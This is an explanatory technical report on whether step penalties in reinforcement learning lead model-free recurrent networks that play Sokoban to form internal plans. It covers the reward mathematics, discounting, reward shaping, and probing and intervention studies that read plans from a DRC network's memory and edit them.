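# Do step penalties in reinforcement learning make neural networks plan internally, and how can this be tested?

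## What are step penalties and internal planning, and why might one lead to the other?

A step penalty is a small fixed negative reward that an agent receives for every action until its task ends. Designers use it to make agents finish sooner. Internal planning is computation inside a neural network that forms sequences of future actions, evaluates their consequences and uses that evaluation to guide the next action. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network with no built-in planner to play the puzzle game Sokoban, and found that it behaved in many ways like a planner. Other researchers have since looked inside networks of the same design and found what appear to be plans. These networks were trained with a step penalty, but also with a bonus for finishing, a time limit and puzzles that one careless move can make unsolvable. How much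 the penalty contributed to the planning, if at all, is an open question.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical signal. At each time step the agent observes the *state* of its environment, chooses an *action* and receives a *reward*, which may be positive, negative or zero. The action changes the state, and the cycle repeats. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an ending, such as a solved puzzle or an expired time limit. The *return* from time *t* is the sum of all rewards from then on, with distant rewards counting for less:

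G(t) = R(t) + γR(t+1) + γ²R(t+2) + …

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number below 1. The Sokoban studies most relevant to this report use γ = 0.97, so a reward thirty steps away counts about 40% as much as an immediate one.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and a *value function* estimates the return the agent can expect if it keeps following its policy. In the systems discussed here, a single neural network computes both. After the agent acts, the training algorithm compares the return with the network's estimate and adjusts the network's weights to make the action more probable if the return was higher, or less probable if it was lower. Rewards affect training only through these returns. Two networks that choose the same actions receive the same rewards, even if one plans and the other follows rules of thumb, so a step penalty can favour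 planning only by changing which actions lead to higher returns.

Some agents have a *model* of their environment, a simulator that predicts the next state and reward for any action. A *model-based* agent uses the simulator to try out actions before choosing one. A *model-free* agent has no simulator and isn't explicitly trained to build one; it learns a direct mapping from observations to actions. In *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Weber, Racanière and colleagues (2017) gave a Sokoban agent a learned simulator. The agent simulated one future for each available move and fed the results to its policy network. It solved 85% of levels when the simulated futures were five steps long, while a standard model-free network solved fewer than 60% and a larger one solved 70%. Two years later, however, Guez and colleagues reported that a model-free network solved 99% of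 levels of the same kind, while the simulator-equipped agent solved 84% when they retrained it in their own framework.

### Sokoban

Sokoban takes place on a grid of floor squares and walls, with some boxes and an equal number of targets. The player moves up, down, left or right. Moving into a box pushes it one square further, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The player wins by getting every box onto a target.

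The game is difficult because the player can push boxes but never pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, and if the corner is not a target, the level can no longer be solved. A box against a long wall can slide along the wall but never leave it. A push that makes the level unsolvable may come early and look like progress, and the player may not notice the mistake until trying to place the last box. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* that the game is PSPACE-complete. This means that no known method solves every level in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the board.

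Memorising solutions does not help much either. Weber and colleagues generated a new level for each episode and found that fewer than 0.7% of 40 million levels were repeats. Guez and colleagues released a large set of levels in three grades, which later studies also use. The "unfiltered" levels come straight from the generator. A small trained network failed to solve the "medium" levels in ten attempts, and a larger network failed ten times on the "hard" levels.

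The levels have four boxes on a 10×10 board, counting the surrounding wall. The reward scheme in the study that gave rise to the present question, Garriga-Alonso, Taufeeque and Gleave (2024), in *Planning behavior in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, is as follows:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Each step | −0.1 |
| Pushing a box onto a target | +1 |
| Pushing a box off a target | −1 |
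| Finishing the level | +10 |

In evaluation an episode stops after 120 steps. During training the limit varies at random between 91 and 120.

Ignoring the discount, an agent that finishes a level earns 14 minus a tenth of the number of steps it took, so a thirty-step solution earns 11 and a fifty-step solution earns 9. An agent that gets a box stuck in a corner and wanders until time runs out receives 12 in penalties, partly offset by any reward for boxes it placed. The penalty for a single step is small compared with the bonus for finishing, but twenty wasted steps cancel the reward for placing two boxes.

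Papers report different sizes for the step penalty. Weber and colleagues devised the scheme with −0.1 per step, to encourage agents to finish levels faster. Guez and colleagues write that they follow it, but give the penalty as −0.01. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) also gives −0.01. If the printed figures are right, signs of planning have appeared under penalties that differ by a factor of ten, so that a fifty-step solution reduces the total reward by 5 in one setting and 0.5 in the other. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty, because the agents also differed in other ways. The agent that Bush and colleagues studied trained for 250 million steps rather than two billion, saw the board as symbols instead of pixels, and could choose to stand still, which the original agent of Garriga-Alonso and colleagues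 could not.

### The DRC network

All three planning studies use a Deep Repeating ConvLSTM, or DRC, which Guez and colleagues introduced. An LSTM (long short-term memory) is a recurrent network, which means it carries a memory from one moment to the next. It has learned gates that control what it stores, keeps and outputs. A convolution applies the same small set of weights at every position of a grid. A ConvLSTM combines the two, so its memory is a grid. In the Sokoban networks, this grid has the same layout as the board, and every layer holds 32 memory values for each square.

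For each observation the network goes through the following steps.

1. An encoder, made of convolutional layers, turns the picture of the board into a grid of features.
2. The bottom ConvLSTM layer combines these features with its own memory and with the latest output of the top layer, and updates its memory. Each layer above does the same with the features, its own memory and the output of the layer below.
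3. One pass through the stack is a *tick*. The network makes several ticks on the same observation with the same weights, and each tick starts from the memory that the previous one left behind.
4. After the last tick, a small fully connected network reads the top layer's output and produces the probabilities of the moves and an estimate of the value.
5. The agent moves, the board changes, and the memory passes on to the next step.

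The name DRC(D,N) records the number of layers D and the number of ticks N. A DRC(3,3) therefore has three layers and makes three ticks per action, which amounts to nine layers of computation in sequence before each move. If *s* stands for the whole memory, *i* for the encoded observation and *f* for one pass through the stack, the update at time *t* is

s(t) = f(f(f(s(t−1), i(t)), i(t)), i(t)).

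The version that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues trained has 1.29 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. Its small size is one reason it attracts people who want to study how a network works internally.

Two features of this design matter for step penalties. First, the convolutions in the stack cover 3×3 squares, so information travels only one square per layer, or about nine squares in nine layers. Guez and colleagues added a shortcut that feeds averages and maxima over the whole board back to every square, but this loses some detail about where things are. Computing a long route around several walls may therefore take more ticks than the network has before each action. Second, the network's memory persists, so it can continue the computation at the next step.

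Every action, even a useless one, gives the network three more ticks. An agent that cannot stand still can get them by walking in a circle, which Garriga-Alonso and colleagues call *pacing*, but each step incurs a penalty of 0.1. Experimenters can also add ticks without a penalty by using a *thinking step*, in which they show the network the same observation again and do not carry out its chosen action. When Guez and colleagues inserted up to ten thinking steps at the start of each episode, their networks' success on medium levels rose by about 5%, an increase known as the *planning effect*.

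### Plans, search and rules of thumb

Guez and colleagues took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning. They argued that a planner should cope with unfamiliar layouts, learn from relatively little data and do better with more time to compute, and their network did all three. They asked whether anyone would really deny that a network plans, just because it contains no explicit simulator, if it had learned to imitate a planning program almost perfectly. But some other mechanism might produce the same behaviour. Bush and colleagues called the alternative "complex learned heuristics", which are learned rules that map features of the present situation to an action without evaluating what follows.

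A network that plans can be hard to tell apart from one that follows a simple rule. Suppose the agent is to the left of a box and an empty target is just to the right of the box. A network with the rule "if a box is next to an empty target, push it on" moves right. A network that works out a route for all four boxes that includes this push also moves right, and it gets the same reward.

Now suppose the target is at the mouth of a corridor, with another box and another target at the far end. The rule still gives "push right", which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent should instead push the first box out of the way, go down the corridor and deal with the other box before coming back. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels like this. Their trained DRC solved none of them in normal play, but it solved the vast majority when given several thinking steps first. The same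 network can therefore make either the greedy or the far-sighted move, depending on how many ticks it has had.

Even that result does not rule out heuristics. One could add a clause to the rule ("unless the target blocks a corridor"), suppose that the longer rule takes a few more ticks to apply, and keep adding clauses as the tests get harder. At some point the list becomes less plausible than a plan, but behaviour alone does not show when. So the more recent studies define planning by what happens inside the network.

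Garriga-Alonso and colleagues define a *plan* as a complete sequence of future actions that the agent represents before taking them. A network *causally represents* a plan if the represented sequence also helps determine what the agent does, so that altering the representation alters the behaviour to match. *Search* is a stronger notion, which requires the network to generate several whole or partial plans, compare their predicted value and select one. A network could causally represent a plan without searching, for instance by building up one route and following it.

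Bush and colleagues set three conditions for planning. The agent must form plans and evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence its actions. They leave open how the agent makes the predictions, because requiring an explicit simulator would exclude model-free agents by definition. The evaluation condition is the hardest to establish. A network that stores its next twenty moves and then makes them meets the other two conditions, but it may not have predicted the consequences of those moves.

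Researchers check such conditions with two tools. The first is a *probe*, a simple model, usually linear, trained to predict a given piece of information from the network's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs. Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, from the 32 memory values at one square, whether the agent would later push a box off that square and in which direction. With five possible answers (up, down, left, right and never), each probe has only 160 weights, so it has little capacity to work out the solution itself. They also trained the same kind of probe on the raw board. If that probe does much worse, the information must come from the network's own computation.

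A successful probe shows that the network's activations contain information about future moves, but not that the network uses it. Testing this requires an *intervention*, which means editing the activations and observing what the agent does. The probe's weights for the answer "left" form a direction in the space of activations, and adding that direction to the memory at a square should make the network represent "the box here goes left". If the agent then changes the box's route to match the edit, the representation plays a causal role in its behaviour.

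### Three claims about the penalty

In the abstract of the 2024 paper, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues link step penalties to planning. They write that their network appears to take time to think by pacing "despite the per-step penalties", and they infer that training incentivises planning capabilities. Pacing incurs penalties without advancing the puzzle, and training tends to remove behaviour that reduces reward. If pacing survives, it presumably gains more reward than it loses, most likely by giving the network time to find a better plan.

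"Training" in that inference includes the finishing bonus, the discount, the levels and the time limit as well as the penalty, and the authors do not single out the penalty as the cause. A reader could still come away with any of three claims about the penalty.

One hypothesis is that the step penalty causes planning. With the penalty, a short solution gets more reward than a long one. An agent that compares routes before moving will find short solutions more often, so training strengthens the computation that compares routes. If this is right, a network trained without the penalty but otherwise in the same way should plan less or not at all.

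**The penalty fails to prevent planning.** Sokoban already rewards foresight, because an agent that locks a box in a corner loses the bonus of 10. On this account, the penalty discourages extra moves, but at 0.1 a move it is too small to stop the agent from taking the few it needs. A network trained without the penalty should plan about as well, and perhaps pace more. This reading best fits the word "despite" in the abstract.

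**The penalty changes only the timing of the computation.** The network has to work out its route at some point. It can do this while pacing before the first push, during moves it would make anyway, or in the ticks before a single action. A higher penalty discourages pacing, which adds steps, and should shift the planning to the other two. The plans would be as good as before but would form at different times, so a researcher who counted only pacing would wrongly conclude that the amount of planning had changed.

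Whether step penalties lead to internal planning may also depend on their size, since a penalty of 0.01 per step might be too small to matter, while a penalty of 1 could substantially change behaviour.

No probe or intervention on one trained network can decide between these three claims, because all of them are compatible with finding plans inside it. They make different predictions about what would have happened under another reward scheme, so testing them requires training more networks while changing only the step penalty. Bush and colleagues argue in detail that a DRC plans, and they list the role of training factors such as architecture and environment dynamics as a question for future work.

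## How does a step penalty change the best behaviour?

A step penalty affects behaviour only by changing the return, so one can work out on paper which behaviour it favours. The answer depends on whether training discounts later rewards and on how long a failed episode lasts.

### Without discounting

Suppose an agent receives a reward R for solving its task, and pays c for every step until the episode ends. Let p be the probability that it succeeds and E[T] the average length of an episode. Without discounting, its expected return is

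pR − cE[T].

If c = 0, only p counts. A policy that solves a level in 30 steps and one that wanders about and solves it in 80 both receive R, so training does not favour the quicker one. Any positive c gives the quicker policy a higher return. But if the environment always runs for exactly 100 steps, every policy loses 100c, and the penalty changes nothing because the agent cannot avoid any of the steps.

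Many of the avoidable steps occur in failed episodes. Suppose R = 10 and an agent has two options. If it acts at once, it solves 80% of levels, in 10 steps each. If it first takes four thinking steps, which here incur the penalty c like any other step, it solves 95%, in 14 steps each.

| | Acting at once | Thinking first | Advantage of thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| c = 0.1, failures run to a 100-step limit | 5.2 | 7.67 | 2.47 |
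| c = 0.1, failures end as soon as successes | 7 | 8.1 | 1.1 |

When failures run to the limit, acting at once takes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 28 steps on average, and thinking first takes 0.95 × 14 + 0.05 × 100 = 18.3. Thinking adds four steps to each success but prevents some very long failures, so the penalty widens its advantage. When failures end as soon as successes do, the averages are 10 and 14 steps. Thinking then adds four steps and saves none, so the agent does better to act at once when c is above 1.5/4 = 0.375.

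More generally, suppose k thinking steps raise the success probability from p to q, the solution itself takes T steps, and failed episodes run to a limit of H steps. Thinking shortens the average episode if (q − p)(H − T) is greater than qk. In the example, this holds for any limit above about 35 steps. So the same penalty can encourage or discourage thinking, depending on how long failures last. Failures in Sokoban are long because a box stuck in a corner doesn't end the episode.

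### With discounting

The Sokoban agents, however, learn from discounted returns, and there the penalty does much less than one might expect. An agent that pays c at each of T steps pays a discounted total of

c + γc + γ²c + … + γ^(T−1)c = c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ).

If the final reward R arrives after T steps of delay, the return is

γ^T R − c(1 − γ^T)/(1 − γ) = γ^T (R + c/(1 − γ)) − c/(1 − γ).

(If R arrives together with the last action, R/γ replaces R in the second expression and the argument still holds.) The last term is the same whatever the agent does. The rest is the return of an agent that receives no penalty and a final reward of R + c/(1 − γ). A step penalty is therefore equivalent to a larger final bonus. With γ = 0.97, a penalty of 0.1 raises the bonus from 10 to 13.3, and a penalty of 0.01 raises it to 10.3.

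If the final reward is the only other reward and episodes end only at success, an agent that never succeeds is penalised forever, and its γ^T is zero. The expected return of every policy is then E[γ^T] times a positive number, minus a constant, and c affects only the number and the constant. So the ranking of policies is the same for c = 0, c = 0.1 and c = 5, and even when R = 0 and the penalty is the only reward.

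Because of the discount, shorter solutions earn a higher return even without a step penalty. This matters for the hypothesis that the penalty causes planning by making short solutions more rewarding. Leaving the box rewards aside, the return for a 30-step solution is 1.83 higher than for a 50-step solution when c = 0, and 2.44 higher when c = 0.1, so the discount accounts for three quarters of the margin at that penalty. With a penalty of 0.01 the margin is 1.89, and the discount accounts for nearly all of it. Removing the penalty but keeping γ = 0.97 therefore still leaves an incentive to finish quickly.

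A larger penalty also cannot make a discounted agent more careful. Suppose one plan reaches the goal in 10 steps with probability 0.8 and otherwise ends in a trap with no way out, while another always reaches it in 20 steps. With γ = 0.97, E[γ^T] is 0.59 for the risky plan and 0.54 for the safe one, so the risky plan is better at every value of c. Without discounting, any penalty gives the risky plan an expected total reward of minus infinity, so the safe plan is better. Koenig and Liu (2000) showed in *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* that with undiscounted action penalties, the optimal plan is certain to reach the goal if any plan is, and that discounting removes this guarantee. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (2024) gives an extreme example in which the policy with the highest discounted return has a total reward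 of minus infinity. A stuck box is a trap with no way out, at least until the time limit.

### Where the equivalence fails

The assumptions rarely hold exactly in real training setups. The equivalence fails when an agent can stop incurring the step penalty without succeeding, or when it can receive rewards before it succeeds.

If training treats the time limit as a real ending, an agent that fails an episode of H steps avoids all the penalties that would have followed. At the start of the episode, avoiding them is worth γ^H c/(1 − γ). For a 120-step limit, c = 0.1 and γ = 0.97, this is 0.09, which is negligible next to the 5.3 that the enlarged bonus is worth thirty steps away. But ten steps before the limit, avoiding the later penalties is worth about 2.5.

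The alternative is to treat the limit as an interruption. Training then adds the estimated value of the last state to the return, as if the episode had gone on. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017) call this partial-episode bootstrapping in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. For a hopeless level, a correct estimate is −c/(1 − γ), which restores the equivalence. Their gridworld shows how much the choice can affect behaviour. It has goals worth 50 and 20, episodes of three steps, and a penalty of 1 for moving but none for standing still. An agent that received the remaining time as an input learned to stay put when it could not reach a goal in time. An agent without that input walked towards the nearest goal even when it could not reach it in time, and with bootstrapping it went for the most valuable goal.

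If failure ends the episode, an agent can avoid further step penalties by failing quickly. With R = 10 and γ = 0.97, a 30-step solution that is certain to succeed has a negative return once the penalty c exceeds 0.2, so the agent would do better to quit immediately if quitting had a return of zero. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of a similar problem in training language models to give shorter answers. A model penalised for every step may learn to stop before it has solved the problem, so the paper recommends discounting instead. When a wrong answer earns zero reward, a step penalty favours reaching it sooner, while discounting does not.

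A step penalty can change which route is best because it enlarges the final bonus but leaves the intermediate rewards for individual boxes unchanged. Suppose a Sokoban agent can place a box at step 5 instead of step 25, but would then finish at step 33 instead of step 30. With γ = 0.97, placing the box earlier adds 0.39 to the return. Finishing later subtracts 0.35 without a penalty and 0.47 with a penalty of c = 0.1 per step, so the detour is worthwhile only without the penalty. The effect is small, and it concerns the order in which the agent collects its rewards more than the amount of foresight it needs.

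### When thinking pays

The discounted formula also gives a simple rule for thinking. Acting at once is worth pγ^T times the enlarged bonus, and thinking for k steps first is worth qγ^(T+k) times the same bonus, with the same constant subtracted from both. So thinking pays only if

q/p > γ^(−k).

The penalty no longer appears in the condition. In the example, q/p is 0.95/0.8 = 1.19, and four thinking steps at γ = 0.97 require a factor of 1.13, so thinking is worthwhile. For the same improvement, five steps would still be worthwhile, but six would not. If thinking also shortens the solution by m steps, the exponent becomes −(k − m), and when m exceeds k, thinking can be worthwhile even if the success rate does not rise.

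The rule limits how much thinking is worthwhile for an already competent agent. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time can raise its success rate by a factor of at most 1.25, which justifies at most seven steps of thinking. At 95%, the largest possible factor is 1.05, which justifies only one step. These limits apply to each situation separately, so an agent with a high overall success rate may still benefit from thinking longer on the levels it finds hard.

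The rule, like the equivalence behind it, assumes that failed episodes never end. If they end as soon as successful ones do, the best choice depends on c again. In the example with discounting, thinking then has an advantage of 0.30 without a penalty and 0.02 at c = 0.1, and it becomes the worse choice from about c = 0.107. This threshold is well below the 0.375 in the undiscounted calculation because discounting already lowers the value of a delayed reward.

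In *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, Hanna and Corrado (2025) add "thought actions" to the standard model of reinforcement learning. These change an internal thought state but neither affect the environment nor earn a reward, so taking k of them multiplies the value of what follows by γ^k. They prove that an optimal policy never takes a thought action, because if thinking leads to a better move, a policy that makes that move immediately is better still. This result at first seems incompatible with the argument above.

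The toy agent has no such policy. It reaches 95% only by taking the four extra steps, presumably because its network is too small or runs too few ticks to compute the better move at once. The theorem's "optimal" policy is the best of all possible mappings from situations to actions, and a small network with a few ticks per move may be unable to represent it. Whether extra steps of thinking are worthwhile therefore depends on what the network can do without them.

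Their proof also assumes that no reward is negative. Otherwise, if acting is penalised and thinking is not, an agent may think merely to delay the penalty. A stuck Sokoban agent that could think without being penalised would have no better option than to keep thinking. Pacing would not help it avoid the penalty, since every step of pacing is penalised as much as a useful step.

### The same optimum, learned differently

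Even when two reward schemes have the same best policy, an agent may learn that policy much faster under one than under the other, or get stuck during training before finding it.

The standard theory of such reward changes comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. They asked which rewards a designer can add to a task without changing its optimal policy. Their answer was to give every state *s* a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and to add

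F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

whenever the agent moves from state *s* to state *s′*. A designer might give higher potentials to states closer to the goal, so that the agent receives a hint at every step. The sum of the hints collapses, because each potential gained on entering a state is lost again on leaving it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws the practical consequence that no policy can raise its return by going round in circles. Ng and colleagues also proved that additions of any other form may change the optimal policy, unless one knows more about the task.

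A step penalty fits this form. If every state has the same potential, c/(1 − γ), then F is −c at every step. Grześ (2017) showed in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* that when an episode stops after N steps, shaping changes the return by γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0). With the constant potential, this is the formula derived above. The agent can't control the potential of its first state, but it can influence where and when the episode ends, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero wherever an episode stops. An ordinary step penalty violates this requirement at every ending, which is why early failures and time limits cause problems. To satisfy it, a designer would set the penalty on the last step to c/(1 − γ) instead of c, which in Sokoban means 3.33 instead of 0.1. Every episode would then have the same total discounted penalty, whatever its length, and this penalty could serve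 as a control in an experiment.

Even a penalty that doesn't change the best behaviour can change how a learner explores. Many algorithms keep a *Q-value* for each action in each state, an estimate of the return after taking that action. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner with potential-based shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner without them whose initial Q-values are higher by the potential of each state. A penalised learner whose Q-values start at zero resembles an unpenalised learner that starts too optimistic. Each action it tries turns out worse than it expected, which makes the untried actions look better and leads it to explore them.

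Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, in *Reward function and initial values*, tested the effect of the starting values in a 20×20 maze. Optimistic values made the agent search the maze systematically, and it found the goal sooner than by moving at random. With pessimistic values, it kept returning to places it had already visited, and learning took so long that the researchers left those runs out. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, found that subtracting a constant from every reward also helps exploration with deep networks.

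A step penalty can make learning much faster. Koenig and Simmons (1996), in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, compared a reward for reaching the goal with a penalty for every action. Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) summarise the analysis in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*. If a Q-learner's value estimates start at zero and it receives only the goal reward, the time it needs may grow exponentially with the number of states, because it moves at random until it first reaches the goal. With the penalty, the time grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states.

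Sowerby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, and the penalty again led to faster learning. They attribute part of this to the *action gap*, the difference in value between the best action and the next best. Estimation errors can easily obscure a small gap. The gap was 0.0024 with a goal reward of 1 and 0.0485 with a penalty of 1 per step. The second gap is about 20 times the first because, at this discount, a penalty of 1 per step is equivalent to a final bonus of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Raising the goal reward to 20 would therefore have given this part of the advantage without a penalty. In Sokoban, again ignoring the box rewards, a penalty of 0.1 enlarges the gaps by a third and a penalty of 0.01 by 3%. Larger gaps also mean larger updates to the weights, unless the training algorithm rescales them.

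A penalty also gives the agent something to learn from before its first success. *MountainCar* is a standard task in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. *Stochastic Resetting Accelerates Reinforcement Learning Beyond Random Search* (2026) examines whether returning the agent to its start at random moments speeds up learning. With a penalty of 1 per step, resetting didn't help even in a version with a deeper valley, because every move already gave the agent feedback and finding the goal no longer held learning back. This early feedback is probably less of an advantage in Sokoban, since the agent also receives a reward whenever it gets a single box onto a target.

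Penalties can also prevent learning. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, trained agents to find and remember an invisible path across a grid, where a step off the path sends the agent back to the start. With only a reward of 1 for success, five networks with memory succeeded in 14% to 20% of episodes. The researchers then added a penalty of 1/128 for each step off the path. The optimal policy stayed the same, but success fell to zero in all five networks and in a sixth without memory. An agent has to step off the path to discover where it runs, and these agents learned not to explore. When the researchers added a bonus for visiting new places, the networks with memory recovered, and the best of them succeeded in 59% of episodes.

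The most likely reason a penalty helped in the chain but did so much damage here is that agents on the invisible path could avoid it by standing still. A true step penalty also applies when the agent stands still. The damage from this selective penalty is therefore weak evidence that a uniform penalty would suppress exploration in Sokoban. It does show that leaving the best behaviour unchanged doesn't guarantee what training will produce.

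The results on optimistic starting values may not carry over to the Sokoban networks. Those results concern algorithms that pick the action with the highest Q-value, whereas the Sokoban networks learn from the difference between the return and their own estimate of it. If that estimate starts near zero, penalised returns will at first fall below it, and training will make the actions the agent has just taken less likely. This should encourage variety, but the effect should fade once the estimate accounts for the penalty.

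An agent can learn to think early in training and stop later. Hanna and Corrado illustrate this with a row of ten states and a goal at the right-hand end. Their agent has two thought states, and its initial policy always moves away from the goal in the first and towards it in the second. After one round of policy improvement, the agent had learned to switch to the second thought state and then move to the goal. After four rounds it no longer switched when it was close to the goal, and after ten it never switched at all. Switching took an extra step, which was useful only while the agent's immediate response was poor. A step penalty that changed the speed of learning could therefore change how much thinking an experimenter finds at a given point in training, even if the networks ended up with the same policy.

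These calculations don't depend on how a network chooses its moves. In the toy example, the return is the same whether the network uses its four extra steps to compare routes or to apply a longer list of rules, and a higher penalty increases the advantage of finishing early in both cases. The penalty favours planning only on levels where the network's rules lead to detours or dead ends and its planning does better. How often that happens depends on the puzzles and the network.

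## Do agents trained without a planner form internal plans?

A step penalty can favour planning only if a network without a built-in planner can learn to plan. Guez and colleagues argued from the DRC's behaviour that it plans, and supported this by comparing it with other networks, including some with planning built into their architecture. Later researchers looked for plans in the DRC's memory and then edited them.

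### Behaviour that resembles planning

Three of the rival networks had some form of planning built in. I2A is the simulator-equipped agent of Weber and colleagues. The value iteration network (VIN) imitates a standard planning method in which each square of a map repeatedly updates its value from its neighbours' values. ATreeC has layers that form a tree of possible action sequences. The table gives the percentage of unfiltered test levels that each network solved after 20 million and after one billion training steps.

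| Network | Built-in planning | 20 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) | No | 80 | 99 |
| ResNet (a deep feed-forward network) | No | 14 | 96 |
| Plain convolutional network | No | 25 | 92 |
| I2A | Yes | 21 | 84 |
| LSTM without a grid-shaped memory | No | 5 | 74 |
| ATreeC | Yes | 1 | 57 |
| VIN | Yes | 12 | 56 |

Guez and colleagues tried 102 combinations of settings for the VIN alone, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the specialised networks' low scores. Built-in planning did help the VIN learn faster on a task that suited it, which was finding a way around obstacles on a 32×32 grid. After a million steps, the VIN solved 80% of levels and the DRC 30%. After ten million, the DRC solved 99% and the VIN 97%.

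The DRC also generalised from little data. When trained on 10,000 levels instead of 900,000, the larger DRC(3,3) had a success rate 6.5 percentage points lower on test levels than on training levels, while the gap for the smaller DRC(1,1) was 33.5 points. With seven boxes per level instead of the four used in training, the DRC(3,3)'s success fell by 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the DRC(1,1) and 34% in the original I2A study.

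The planning effect appeared in a test of five networks on 5,000 medium levels each. Extra ticks did not improve the LSTM without a grid-shaped memory, so they do not help every recurrent network.

These results make planning plausible, but many Sokoban levels seem to require little of it. Guez and colleagues selected the medium levels using a small network, a DRC(1,1) whose memory they reset before every move. It could not continue a computation from one step to the next, yet it solved about 95% of the unfiltered levels. A high score on these levels is therefore weak evidence of planning. The hard levels are a better test. A DRC(9,1) trained on medium levels solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes of evaluation. An explicit tree search guided by a DRC(1,1) solved 94% but took ten hours.

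### Reading plans from the network's memory

If the DRC plans, its memory should contain information about moves it has yet to make. Bush and colleagues tested for two kinds of information about each square of the board:

- The *agent approach direction* is the side from which the agent will next step onto the square.
- The *box push direction* is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off the square.

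Either label can also be "never". Suppose the agent pushes a box two squares to the right and then leaves it alone. Before the first push, the box's starting square and the next square are both labeled "right", and the square where the box ends up is labeled "never". After the first push, the starting square's label changes to "never" too. The researchers could assign these labels only after an episode ended, because they describe what the agent went on to do. A probe that predicts the labels well is therefore predicting the agent's own future actions, which may not be a good solution.

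The probes' training set had 3,000 episodes, and their test set had 1,000 episodes on other levels. Some probes read a single square, and others read the 3×3 patch around it. Both kinds had counterparts that took only the raw board as input.

Most squares are labelled "never", so a probe could achieve high accuracy by always giving that answer. Bush and colleagues therefore used the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of predicted pushes that happen) with recall (the share of actual pushes that the probe predicts). The *macro F1* is the average of the F1 scores for the five possible answers, weighted equally. The following averages come from the scores the paper reports for each answer, using the middle of the network's three layers.

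| Probe input | Agent approach direction | Box push direction |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, one square | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Memory, 3×3 patch | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Raw board, one square | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Raw board, 3×3 patch | 0.46 | 0.52 |

The single-square board probe for boxes has a low average because it scored zero on "up", "down" and "left", despite scoring 0.96 on "never". Including neighbouring squares doubled the score when probing the board but barely raised it when probing the memory. The network evidently stores what will happen at each square in the corresponding part of its memory.

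When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows tended to form connected paths from boxes to targets, and often made up a complete solution early in an episode. The paths also contained mistakes, far more in the agent's route than in the boxes' routes. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network works out the box routes first and adds the agent's movements where needed.

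The plans also improved with time. In 1,000 episodes, the researchers gave the agent five thinking steps (15 extra ticks) and applied the probes after every tick. The macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both kinds of information in all three layers. This is consistent with the network building a plan gradually, which is a likely mechanism for the planning effect, although a slow rule of thumb could produce a similar rise.

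*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) applied similar probes to the network that Garriga-Alonso and colleagues had trained for two billion steps. The paper used the hard levels, where a greedy player fails, and left out the first five steps of each episode because the plan was still forming. The box-direction probe had an F1 of 86.4%, compared with 72.3% for the agent-direction probe. The box-direction probe also correctly predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The two studies' figures are not directly comparable because they used different levels, probe inputs and scoring methods. Both studies found that future box moves were easier to decode than future agent moves.

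### Editing the plan

To test whether the network uses this information, Bush and colleagues built two sets of 200 levels in which the agent normally takes the shorter of two routes. Each set consisted of 25 hand-made designs, each in eight orientations. In one set, the agent could walk to the area with the boxes by a short or a long path. In the other, it could push a box to a target along a short or a long route.

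At every step, the researchers edited the agent's memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route. They also added the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent or box had gone that way. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

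| Layer edited | Agent route, trained vectors | Agent route, random vectors | Box route, trained vectors | Box route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained vectors did better than random vectors in every layer, and the plan that the probes decoded from the edited network usually changed to the long route too. But random vectors also diverted the agent in about 30% of the agent-route levels, and their success varied widely from one vector to the next. Disturbing the memory along the short path may sometimes be enough to make the agent avoid it. When the researchers left out the "never" part of the edit, success fell much more for agent routes than for box routes. So although the agent-route success rate of 98.8% is higher, the clearest evidence that the network follows its represented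 plan is the box-route result in layer 3, where random vectors almost never worked.

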